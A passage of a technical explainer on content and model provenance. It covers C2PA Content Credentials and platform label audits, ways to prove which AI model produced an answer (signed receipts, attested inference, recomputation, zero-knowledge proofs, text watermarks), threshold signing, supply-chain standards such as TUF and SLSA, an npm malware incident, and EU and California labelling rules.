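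| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model made all of it |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model changed or added to existing material |
| compositeSynthetic | It mixes several elements, at least one of them from a model |
| humanEdits | A person made the change |

Each step in the history can have its own value. The lighthouse picture would have the first value for its creation, the last for brightening the sky and the second for removing the boat. If the designer had only brightened the sky, the newest manifest would list only human edits. The AI origin would appear only in the developer's older manifest, so a viewer that displays just the latest step would mislead the reader.

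Editors can also mark which part a model changed. In one C2PA example, the record gives the position of a 415 by 390 pixel rectangle where an AI tool removed a tree. In another, it gives seconds 68 to 72 of a song, where a model replaced a sung phrase. A generator can store the prompt, the random seed and any reference images too. Prompts may contain personal information, so C2PA advises getting the author's consent before storing them.

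Version 2.4 has a separate AI-disclosure assertion that can contain the model's name, an identifier such as a web address, the scientific field and the degree of human involvement. Google's code for the assertion lists three values for human involvement: fully autonomous, prompt-guided and human-validated.

The assertion requires only the model's type, which reveals little. C2PA's own examples are inconsistent, giving the type once as "diffusion", a method of generating images, and once as the name of a software library's format. A developer can therefore include the assertion without naming its model. Even if the developer adds a name and a web address, the assertion doesn't contain a hash of the weights, so it can't show which version or copy of the model ran. Software written for an older version of the specification may ignore the assertion, so it's worth filling in digitalSourceType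 as well.

### What generators attach and platforms keep

A record helps the public only if the generator attaches it, the platform keeps it or reads it before discarding it, and the platform shows the result. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found failures at each of these steps.

OpenAI attaches Content Credentials to videos from Sora, its video generator, but they are easy to lose before anyone uploads the file. A reporter at The Decoder tested a video from January 2026 and found that Sora's download button kept the credentials, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" saved the video without them.

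In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded one Sora video to eight platforms. None kept the signed record, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video might not be real, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. One video is a tiny sample, but platforms process uploads automatically, so other Sora videos were probably losing their records too.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a larger test of labels for an audit published in October 2025. Over three weeks, its staff posted AI-generated images and videos in 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%.

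Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%. The margin of error on Instagram's figure is about seven points either way, which still leaves it far behind LinkedIn.

These audits measured labels, which are weaker evidence than signed records. If a platform reads a record, adds a label and then deletes the record, users can't check the signature and have to trust the platform.

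Some failures began with the generator. Meta AI doesn't seem to attach Content Credentials, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. According to IPTC, Meta AI instead writes a digitalSourceType value into the file's ordinary metadata, without a C2PA signature. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. They could fix this by reading the field, though anyone can edit or delete it. OpenAI and Google's Gemini use the same vocabulary inside signed records.

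TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). Judging by Meta's example, it may not be clear whether this is progress until the next audit.

### When someone removes the record on purpose

Anyone who wants to pass off an AI-generated picture as a photograph can remove its signed record by taking a screenshot. Visible marks are only slightly harder to remove. Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) reports that tutorials for removing Sora's logo appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of the app's release.

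A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a picture is not AI-generated. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels 30% of those. The other 140 are among 940 unlabelled pictures, so an unlabelled picture still has a 15% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 20% for any picture in the feed. If the platform labelled 95%, the chance would fall to about 1%, but the few unlabelled AI-generated pictures would include most of those made to deceive.

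C2PA advises people to be cautious about content with missing or invalid credentials. But a missing record, like a missing signature on a model, is suspicious mainly when the picture is attributed to a publisher that signs all its work.

Content Credentials are much more useful to people who want to prove where their own material came from. If someone circulates a doctored version of the magazine's lighthouse image, the magazine can produce its signed and timestamped file, which a forger can't match without a key that viewers trust. The US Defense Department's media site already lets visitors click on a picture to see its record.

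Signed records work well in a newsroom or a court, where somebody has a reason to ask for the original file. They do little for a person scrolling through a feed whose platform has deleted the records, and they don't help the victim of a fake that never had a signed record.

A valid record also doesn't prove that a scene was real. If someone used a camera that supports Content Credentials to photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen, the camera would sign an accurate statement that it took a photograph.

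Our developer can use its records to show that its service made a particular picture, but a missing record doesn't show that the service didn't make it, because the user could have removed the signature. If a politician accuses the developer of producing a fake that has no record, the developer can't clear itself by pointing out that it signs everything.

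## Proving which model produced an output

Customers who buy access to our developer's largest model can't see what runs on its servers. At busy times the developer could save money by answering with a smaller model, compressing the weights more than it advertises, or returning a cached answer to a similar question. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists these and other substitutions, and argues that customers can't detect them from the text alone if they are rare. A signature on the answer shows only that the developer sent it. Evidence about the model itself can come from the developer's own records, the chip, somebody who reruns the model, or a mathematical proof.

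### A signed answer that names the model

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a format for signed answers. When the model finishes an answer, the server does the following:

1. It hashes the prompt and the answer.
2. It puts both hashes in a short record, together with the model's name and version, the hash of the weights, the time, a number it will never reuse and a running count.
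3. It signs the record with a key that belongs to that server and sends the signature along with the answer.

The customer's software downloads the public keys from the developer's website, rebuilds the record and checks the signature. It rejects repeats, and normally anything more than five minutes old. An auditor can follow the hashes back through signed records of the deployment, the weights and the training data.

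Signing each output adds almost no overhead. A routing service that resells access to the developer's model can't pass off another model's answer as the developer's, because it doesn't have the developer's key. But the developer's own software fills in the hash of the weights, so if the developer answers with a small model and writes the large model's hash in the record, every check still succeeds.

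Sharif's proposal is an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It dates from 31 March 2026 and expired on 2 October, and the IETF never adopted it. The customer needs ten fields to rebuild the record, but the headers that carry the signature omit two of them, the model's version and the deployment's identifier. The developer removes an old public key from its website 30 days after replacing it, so a customer with a year-old dispute would have to ask the developer for the key. The draft uses ECDSA on the P-256 curve and leaves post-quantum signatures for later.

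*AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), a competing draft, signs similar fields with ML-DSA. Another, *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), has the provider sign its own name and the model's. Both still require trusting the provider about which model ran.

### Attested inference

The developer can keep the signing key inside a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor described earlier. Its staff then can't sign a false record without changing the program or breaking the chip. *AIR v1* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, specifies receipts for this arrangement. A typical exchange would go like this:

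1. The chip measures the serving program as it loads, and the program generates a key pair.
2. The program hashes the weights that it reads from disk, since the chip's measurement doesn't cover them.
3. For each request, the program signs a receipt with the hashes of the model, the prompt and the answer, plus a hash of the chip's attestation report.
4. The customer checks the receipt, and then checks that the report comes from a genuine chip, shows the expected program and is tied to the key that signed the receipt.

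*AIR v1* standardises only the check of the receipt. A customer who skips the report has a signature from an unknown key.

Companies already sell this. Phala's *Private Inference* offers a signed receipt for every answer and runs on servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors. Phala puts the slowdown at 5 to 15%, but independent measurements suggest it can be smaller. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 processors lost 4 to 8% of their throughput. Asad and Grunseid, whose company sells such services, measured a slowdown of about 1.5% for a model with 229 billion weights on four of NVIDIA's newer B200 processors.

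Each time the main processor started an operation on the graphics processor, there was a fixed delay of about 12 microseconds, and generating a single token can take nearly 200 operations. In a synthetic test, each step took 2.4 times as long with protection. Bundling all the operations into one command reduced the slowdown to 4%.

A receipt is only as trustworthy as the program that produces it. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?*, an outside audit of several such services, found that every Phala model offered through a service called Redpill started from a development image that let the operator log in to the machine. The chip's measurement included the operator's login keys, so the attestation was accurate, but a customer who didn't study the configuration would have missed the problem. The auditor rated another provider, Tinfoil, higher because its operator couldn't change anything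 that affected how the service handled prompts.

As with training in trusted hardware, the evidence is weaker if the developer owns the servers, because an owner can extract a chip's attestation key.

Tinfoil (2026) applied the method to safety testing. An outside auditor supplies a test, a laboratory supplies its weights, and both run inside the protected area, so the auditor gets the results without seeing the weights. If the attested program also records the hash of the weights, customers can later compare it with the hash on their receipts to check whether the model they use is the one the auditor tested.

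### Running the model again

A checker who has the weights can check an output by rerunning the model. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the checker knows the seed for the server's random numbers, they can repeat the draw.

Suppose the model gives "harbour" a probability of 0.5, "port" 0.3 and "bay" 0.2, and the seed produces the number 0.62. "Harbour" covers the range from 0 to 0.5 and "port" the range from 0.5 to 0.8, so the server has to write "port". A heavily compressed copy might give the three words 0.65, 0.2 and 0.15, in which case the same number would produce "harbour".

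Honest servers sometimes produce different answers too. If rounding changes a word's probability from 0.5 to 0.5001 on another machine, the choice of word changes only when the random number falls between those two values, but this is more likely to happen at least once in a long answer. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing how many requests a server handled at once changed 0.36 to 0.59% of the tokens written by Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. At those rates, only 17 to 34% of 300-token answers would be identical, so a checker who required an exact match would reject most honest answers.

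*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes 1,000 answers from OpenAI's 4o-mini to one prompt with one seed. The model always wrote the same token at most positions, but at a few it wrote different tokens, sometimes five or more. A checker can therefore tolerate a mismatch where two tokens were nearly equally likely, and treat a mismatch elsewhere as suspicious.

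*DiFR* (2025) turns such comparisons into a score. It detected a model compressed to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens of output. The AUC is the chance that a random cheating answer looks more suspicious than a random honest one. It also limits the errors at any cut-off the checker chooses:

(false-alarm rate) · (miss rate) ≤ 1 − AUC

With an AUC of 0.999, a checker who accepts false alarms on 1% of honest answers misses at most 10% of the cheating ones. But at ten honest answers a second, that is 8,640 false accusations a day, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the AUC alone no longer guarantees that the checker catches any cheating. A checker should therefore add up the scores of many answers before accusing a provider. In a second version of the method, the provider also sends compressed fingerprints of the model's internal numbers, and two tokens are enough to reach the same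 AUC.

The version that uses only tokens adds no work for the provider. The checker needs the weights, the seed and the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions from the provider. Anyone can get the weights of our developer's open-weight model, so a customer who also has the seed and prompt could check a hosting company that claims to serve it. Customers of a closed model can't do this, but an auditor whom the developer trusts with the weights could.

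Running a large model also takes expensive equipment. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a customer have someone else run an open-weight model and still verify the result. For Llama 2-70B, the customer needs 179 MB of local storage, compared with 140 GB to run the model locally.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

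It is possible to check a long calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. If a provider claims that *A*·*B* = *C*, the customer can pick a random list of numbers *r* and test whether *A*·(*B*·*r*) = *C*·*r*. For example:

- *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The provider claims that *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).
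- The customer picks *r* = (2, 3). Then *B*·*r* = (28, 38) and *A*·(28, 38) = (104, 236).
- *C*·*r* is also (104, 236), so the claim passes. If the provider had written 23 instead of 22, the first number would have been 107.

For tables with 4,000 rows and columns, the test takes about 48 million multiplications instead of 64 billion. A proof of inference combines many similar tests with lookups in fixed tables for the steps that aren't multiplications. The provider first commits to the weights and the intermediate values, then hashes those commitments to get the random numbers, so the customer doesn't have to take part. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider also masks everything it reveals, which keeps the weights secret.

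Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November. The company built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Maverick appears to be the largest model with a published proving speed, although *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) converted a DeepSeek model into provable form, and some DeepSeek models are larger than Maverick.

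Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor, or a request of 1,024 tokens in about nine seconds. The proof is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Proving used 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as processing the same text normally. VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

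FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof checks only one of them. An optional setting checks every token of the answer, but by a looser standard. The proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and always picks the most likely token, while ordinary servers use floating-point numbers and random draws. Anthropic compared 192 ordinary answers with the whole-number version, and none matched that version's first choice at every position, according to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to prove its answers by the strict standard.

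*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) takes that route with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. One graphics processor proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. The proof covers every token of the answer, the random draws and the point where the model stopped, whereas FlashProve would accept an answer that the provider had cut short.

Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the ordinary model's first choice at only 86.3% of positions. On two other Qwen models, the conversion lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic by at most 1.7 percentage points, so much of the disagreement may be harmless. The proof is 134.8 MiB and isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable would therefore suit our developer's published model, whose weights are already public, better than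 its private one.

### Proofs that check a sample

Song's system does not change the ordinary floating-point server. It proves only randomly chosen pieces of the server's work, allowing a tolerance for rounding error. In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix work fell outside the tolerance. If the blocks were independent, the true false-alarm rate is probably below two in a million.

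If a share *b* of the work is wrong and the proof checks *k* random pieces, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − *b*)ᵏ

If half the work is wrong, seven random checks catch the provider more than 99% of the time. But the provider generates the random sample by hashing its own commitments, so it can change a detail and try again until the sample misses the bad work. To allow for 2⁶⁴ attempts, Song uses 105 checks in each of three groups. A cheating provider passes one group with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so its chance of success over 2⁶⁴ attempts is only about 2⁻⁴¹.

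At that setting, a provider can get just under half of the work wrong without any risk of being caught. Lowering the limit to a tenth takes 691 checks in each group and 6.6 times as much proving work. The tolerance is reasonable for catching a provider that swaps in a smaller model, since that makes nearly all of the work wrong, but it won't catch somebody who alters a few words. The prototype is also slow, taking 450 seconds to prove an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tried sampled proofs on Llama-2-70B, but only in one run, using a whole-number version of the model.

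Sampling takes much less computation without zero knowledge. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider hashes all the intermediate values of a run into a Merkle tree and reveals the values along one path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the customer's check took about 12 milliseconds. An older full proof system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a run of the same model. Each check reveals some weights, so this method also suits open models best.

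### Signatures inside the text

All of this evidence travels beside the answer, and a customer who copies the text into an email leaves it behind. The same happens to Content Credentials when someone takes a screenshot. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hide a signature in the choice of words, where anyone with the public key can check it. In simplified form, the server works like this:

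1. The model writes an opening passage *m* as usual.
2. The server signs it, giving σ = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)).
3. For each bit of σ, the model drafts the next few tokens, and the server hashes the draft down to one bit. If the bit is wrong, the model writes another draft.

Suppose the next bit of σ is 1. The draft "the old harbour" hashes to 0, so the server discards it. The draft "a stone harbour" hashes to 1, so the server keeps it. About half of all drafts fail, so generating the text takes roughly twice as much computation. The bits of σ look random to anyone without the public key, so the surviving drafts look like the model's ordinary writing. To check a text, the reader's software hashes the opening, reads one bit from each later block and runs Verify.

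The method needs a lot of text because an Ed25519 signature has 512 bits. At one bit for every four tokens, it takes 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. When the model has no choice of words, as when it quotes a law, every draft is the same and the bit may come out wrong. Fairoze and colleagues therefore add an error-correcting code, which stores the signature with redundancy. If the code doubles the length, the answer needs about 3,000 words. Packing two bits into each block would halve the length, but each block would take four attempts on average.

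Paraphrasing damages the signature quickly. A rewritten block still gives the right bit half the time by chance, so rewriting a fifth of the blocks makes about a tenth of the bits wrong, which a strong error-correcting code might repair. Rewriting every block makes about half the bits wrong, as in unrelated text. If the software finds the blocks by counting tokens, one extra word near the start shifts all the later blocks. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes later work by Fairoze's group showing that a public watermark could in principle resist both forgery and editing, but that current embedding methods are too fragile to make this practical.

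Public checking also makes some forgery possible. Because every step except signing is public, someone with one genuine answer can keep its opening, read off σ, and write a different continuation that carries the same bits, and the signature would still verify. Signing an opening of a few hundred words would limit this, but the text would have to be even longer.

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026, when EU rules on labelling AI content took effect. ZURB reports that a complete rewrite removes the watermark, and that detecting the watermark shows only that Claude probably helped write the text.

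### Who holds the keys, and how fast a group can sign

| Method | Key that matters most | Main cost | Where a t-of-n rule fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed answer | The developer's serving key | Milliseconds | Certifying the serving key |
| Attested inference | The chip maker's root key | Roughly 1 to 15% of speed | Approving the program and weights |
| Recomputation | None, if the checker runs the model | A second run by the checker | Requiring several checkers to agree |
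| Zero-knowledge proof | None for the proof itself | 40 to 94 times the work | Signing the commitment to the weights |
| Watermark | The key that signs each opening | About twice the work | Certifying the watermark key |

Our developer's five key holders can't approve answers one by one, because at ten answers a second they would have 864,000 to approve each day. Five machines with FROST shares could, because they can exchange nonce commitments in advance and then need only one round trip per answer, which takes about 0.2 seconds if they are far apart. Mithril, the threshold version of ML-DSA, would take about 0.6 seconds. The machines could also hash each second's answers into a Merkle tree and sign only the root. In a batch of ten, each answer would carry four extra hashes, or 128 bytes.

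But if the machines sign every hash they receive, splitting the key among them only makes it harder to steal. All five will still sign the result if an intruder controls the serving software or the developer swaps the model. To detect this, they would have to recompute each answer, which multiplies the computation needed for serving and brings back the rounding problem.

The group is more useful one level up. Sharif's draft already separates a root key that lasts for years, model keys that last for months, and serving keys that last for days or weeks. The developer could split the first two among its holders and leave the serving keys whole. For 50 servers, the weekly procedure might be:

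1. Each server generates a new key pair inside trusted hardware and produces an attestation report.
2. Each holder checks that the 50 reports show the approved program and the right model.
3. Three of the five holders sign the Merkle root of the 50 public keys, with an expiry date.
4. Each server attaches the group's signature and its own proof of six hashes, or 192 bytes, to its answers.

Somebody who steals a serving key can then sign false answers only until the key expires. But if the certificates last only a week, three absent holders can stop the service from signing, so it is safer to issue them for two weeks and renew them every week.

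The same group can sign a model's commitment for zero-knowledge proofs. FlashProve's commitment covers about 16 million requests, so at ten requests a second the developer would need a new one every 19 days, which the group can manage. The developer would also need about 93 graphics processors just to make the proofs.

Watermarking is the method least suited to a split key. The server needs the signature σ before the model can write past the opening of its answer, so it can't wait to sign a batch of answers together, and every answer would pause for a round trip between the key holders. The holders would also have to sign without seeing the rest of the answer, because the model wouldn't have written it yet.

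## How provenance standards are designed

A model developer may need several formats for one release. An OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) signature covers the model's files, in-toto statements graded under SLSA describe the training run, and an AI bill of materials lists the components. Content Credentials, which use the C2PA format, are embedded in the images the model generates. Users' software uses The Update Framework (TUF) to determine which keys to trust and which release is current. Separate groups designed these standards to address different threats, so the standards handle a missing signature or a stolen key differently.

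| | OMS | TUF | in-toto with SLSA | C2PA | AI bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | A model's files | Files to install, and the current list of them | A build's inputs and output | A picture, video or document | A system's models, datasets and software |
| Who signs | Anyone with a key, certificate or login | Holders of keys on the publisher's list | Usually the build service | The device or program that made or edited the file | Whoever wrote the list |
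| Who decides which signers count | The user | The publisher | The user | C2PA, plus any signers the user adds | The user |
| Signatures per record | One | Several, with a threshold | Several, or one in a Sigstore bundle | One, plus optional identity signatures | Depends on the signing tool |
| Missing signature | The user decides | Reject | The user decides | No conclusion | The user decides |
| Expired certificate or file | Accept if a log entry dates the signature | Reject | As for OMS, if signed through Sigstore | Accept if a timestamp dates the signature | Depends on the signing tool |
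| Revoking a key | Unnecessary with Sigstore; no standard way for a bare key | Root holders sign a new list | Depends on the signing tool | The certificate authority reports it, but checking is optional | Depends on the signing tool |
| Can the signer stay private? | With a bare key, but not in Sigstore's public log | Yes, the list needs keys but no names | Rarely, since the record names the code repository | A person can; the device or program can't | Rarely |
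| Changing the algorithm | Users' software must support it | Root holders list new keys | Users' software must support it | C2PA revises the specification | The author chooses |

The standards differ on expiry because a photograph or a model doesn't go out of date, but an old list of trusted keys may include one that has since been stolen.

The bill of materials specifies the least about signing because it is a list, not a signature format. Sigstore's signing tool, Cosign, supports the two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, as well as in-toto statements. Maruseac and colleagues expected OMS to include details such as the training data and hardware, so that one signature could cover the model's files and part of the bill of materials.

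### One signature or several

OMS stores its signature in a Sigstore bundle. Sigstore requires each bundle to contain exactly one signature, and software must reject a bundle with any other number. The DSSE envelope inside the bundle can hold several signatures, but Sigstore's developers limited bundles to one to keep checking simple and because a bundle has room for only one set of certificates and log evidence.

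In-toto statements can use either arrangement. Tekton, an automated build system, stores them by default in plain DSSE envelopes with one or more signatures and can use Sigstore bundles instead, according to its *OCI Storage Encoding Format*. The bundle keeps the certificate and log entry in the same file, which is convenient for offline users. The plain envelope allows a t-of-n check, but the user's software must get the list of keys to count and the number required from another source.

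If our developer wants three of its five holders to sign an OMS manifest, each of the three could make a separate bundle. The developer would then have to keep the extra bundles outside the model's folder, because the checking software would otherwise reject them as unlisted files. It would also have to give users a program that counts distinct signers. A threshold signature avoids both steps because it fills the bundle's single signature space like any other signature. It only has to use an algorithm that the user's software accepts.

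C2PA allows one signature per record, and a FROST signature can serve as that signature. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the format, also lets any number of people or organisations sign the hashes of particular statements in the record. The editing program includes their signatures before it signs the whole record. A newspaper could require three editors to sign this way, but ordinary viewers wouldn't enforce the rule, and the program that signs last could leave out an editor's signature.

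### TUF's roles

TUF has the t-of-n rule built in. Its *Roles and metadata* defines four required roles (root, targets, snapshot and timestamp), each a set of keys with one job and its own threshold. Sigstore's four files are based on these roles.

Our developer's targets file would list the models that users may install, with their hashes. The targets role can also delegate, for example by letting one team sign only image models. The snapshot stops an attacker from combining one team's old list with another team's new one.

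The user's software starts with the root file it shipped with. It looks for newer root files, checks the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order, and then compares the download with the hash in the targets file.

Replacing the root keys is the most delicate step. FINOS's *Tool release metadata*, the rules for one program that uses TUF, requires each new root file to have the next version number and enough signatures from both the old list of keys and the new one. The old keys' signatures prevent anyone else from declaring themselves the new root, while the new keys' signatures prevent the old holders from installing keys that nobody controls, which would make the next change impossible.

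Suppose our developer's root keys are A, B, C, D and E, and any three can sign.

- If F and G replace D and E, then A, B and C can sign for both lists, so three signatures are enough.
- If F, G and H replace A, B and C, only D and E are on both lists. The developer needs D and E, one departing holder and one new one, which makes four signatures.
- If it replaces all five, it needs six.

With *k* keys on both lists and a threshold of *t*, the change takes 2*t* − *k* signatures, or *t* if *k* is larger than *t*. A group therefore needs fewer signatures per change if it replaces only a few holders at a time.

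A computer that was switched off during several root file changes has to go through them one by one, so the publisher must keep every old root file available. The FINOS program accepts at most 32 root files in one session, which covers more than ten years at three renewals a year.

TUF therefore lets a publisher change its signers and its threshold without sending out new software, but the publisher has to keep renewing files for as long as anyone depends on them. OMS doesn't require this, but its users must find out for themselves whose signature to expect.

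### Malware with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, the set of programming libraries whose infection led OpenAI to replace its app certificates. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how the files came to carry genuine in-toto statements:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from a separate copy. An automated job that measured the size of the software ran the proposed code with the main project's permissions.
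2. That code put altered files into a cache, a store of reusable files that TanStack's release job also used.
3. The release job loaded the altered files. They read a login token from the machine's memory, and the attacker used it to publish to npm and to get signatures through Sigstore.

The provenance statements correctly named the builder, the repository and the release job. A user who checked all three would still have accepted the malware. The worm went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

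The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, described the attack as the first on npm to ship malware with valid provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA disputes that the provenance met Level 3. Its rules for that level forbid one build from altering another's cache, reaching the platform's signing secrets or affecting later builds, and the attack did all three. npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, which doesn't require builds to be isolated from one another. SLSA's published rules support its position, though it has an interest in defending its own standard.

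The attack was therefore possible because the design let the code being built run where it could reach the credential used to vouch for it. A shared cache gave the attacker a way in. Both release jobs that published malware also failed, so an alert for publication from a failed job could have caught the malware within minutes.

Better isolation would not have stopped a second attack three weeks later. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, attackers used a Red Hat employee's stolen GitHub account on 1 June to add malicious code without review. Red Hat's own build jobs then published at least 32 infected packages with valid provenance. Together, the malicious versions averaged about 80,000 downloads a week.

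An independent rebuild of TanStack's code would have exposed the malware, because the clean result would not have matched the published package. Rebuilding the malicious Red Hat code would have reproduced the malware, so the useful check there is on the source. SLSA 1.2 added a Source Track, with levels for how well a project records changes to its code and enforces its controls. A user could then refuse a package whose code nobody reviewed.

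Our developer can add a 3-of-5 threshold signature made outside the build system. If TanStack had required one, its attacker would have had valid provenance but no release signature, because nobody would have asked the key holders to approve publication from a failed job. The signature would help less if the attacker waited for a normal release and the key holders approved whatever hash the build produced.

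### Who gets onto C2PA's trust list

SLSA leaves users to decide which builders to accept. A company with security staff can do that, but someone looking at a photograph can't judge thousands of cameras and editing programs. C2PA therefore publishes a list of approved certificate authorities, and every viewer that follows the specification must include it.

C2PA (2025) describes three sets of rules behind the list. A certificate policy governs the authorities, and any organisation that runs one and meets the policy can join. A conformance programme covers products that sign or check records. Their makers sign a legal agreement and submit evidence, and C2PA publishes the names of products that pass. Separate security requirements set levels of assurance for products that sign. These requirements cover the signing key, the software the product runs on, and how the product protects the picture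 and statements while creating them.

The certificate authority examines the product's design and security, then records its level in the product's certificate. A higher level gives more reason to believe that nobody has tampered with the device or stolen its key. It doesn't guarantee that the scene is real or that the device is still secure a year after the examination, and better key protection would not have prevented Nikon's failure.

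An authority may also leave the list. Viewers can store the dates between which they trust each one. If C2PA ends its trust in an authority on 1 March 2027, a picture with a trusted timestamp from February still passes. A picture without a timestamp fails, because the viewer has to check it against the current date.

C2PA recommends that viewers let users add trust lists besides its own, and a viewer may also offer a private address book of individual signers. The address book must start empty, and only the user can add to it. Regular readers of a local newspaper could add the paper's own certificate to their address books, but anyone who hadn't would still see a signer that isn't on the list.

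### Privacy and exclusion

World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* raises several objections to this system. C2PA wants people to choose whether to record their location or identity, but the company that builds a product may override that choice. Sensitive information that an editor removes may also survive elsewhere. Missing credentials can also lower trust in a picture, which is unfair to people who avoid credentials for their own safety or whose tools don't support them. The Forum cites C2PA's own study of possible harms, in which C2PA concedes that these tools "may result in human rights violations".

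A curated list may also exclude some software makers. The maker of a free editing program may not have the money or staff to prove conformance, so its users' honest edits would rank below those made with a large company's program. The Forum did not review the conformance programme, which opened in June 2025, as its research was ending.

C2PA's defenders have replied to most of these criticisms. The required signature identifies a device or program, and adding a person's name is optional. In an example from the Creator Assertions Working Group, Jane films violence at a protest with her name in the record, and a human rights organisation verifies the footage and removes her name before publishing it. C2PA also argues that web browsers and PDF software have relied on lists of certificate authorities for decades.

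These replies are only partly convincing, because Jane's name is still in the original file, where anyone who seizes her camera or the organisation's computers can read it. She would be safer if the camera had never recorded it. Even if the camera records no name, using the same certificate for every picture links an anonymous photograph to others by the same person. The maker can avoid this by giving the camera a new certificate for each picture, but then the authority must issue far more of them.

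The comparison with browsers is a fair defence of the technology. But browsers can reasonably warn people about a website without a certificate because most legitimate websites now have one, while most legitimate pictures have no Content Credentials. The case for a curated list is strongest when the list is used only to identify known signers, not to rank everyone else.

Security researchers have also criticised the format. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, 2026) concludes that people should not yet rely on it for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. C2PA generally answers critics that the specification is separate from the products built on it, and that the conformance programme deals with faulty products. That doesn't cover every weakness, because the specification itself lets viewers skip the check for revoked certificates. Courts and newsrooms should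 at least require that check.

### Replacing a weak algorithm

The C2PA specification limits signers and viewers to the algorithms on two lists, one allowed and one deprecated. Viewers must still check records that use deprecated algorithms, but nobody may use those algorithms for new records. Software may not support any other algorithm, even as an option, so an attacker can't pick a weak one, as attackers could with JWT login tokens.

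In version 2.3, the deprecated lists are empty and the allowed list has no post-quantum signature algorithms, so moving to ML-DSA requires a new version of the specification and an update to every viewer.

Retiring an old algorithm is also difficult. If C2PA removes ECDSA, ECDSA-signed pictures from 2026 will fail validation even if a post-quantum timestamp proves their age. If it moves ECDSA to the deprecated list, viewers will keep accepting signatures that a forger can make. The trust list has start and end dates for each authority, but the algorithm lists have none. A cut-off date for each algorithm would solve this, provided the timestamp itself used a secure algorithm.

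TUF makes it easier to move to ML-DSA, because the root holders can list ML-DSA keys for any role in the next root file. Users' software must already be able to check ML-DSA signatures, so the publisher has to update that software first.

### What the law requires

Governments have started to influence the design of provenance standards by requiring labels on AI-generated content. Rules in the European Union, California and China are in force in December 2026.

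Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generators must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that AI made or altered them. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The law exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December to comply.

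The Act doesn't name a format, so a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Its drafts combine digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark. Each makes up for the other's weakness, since screenshots remove the metadata and people can copy watermarks.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text, from generators with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start from January to 2 August 2026. Each file must carry a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier. The disclosure must be very hard to remove, as far as feasible. The provider must also offer a free detection tool that doesn't reveal personal information.

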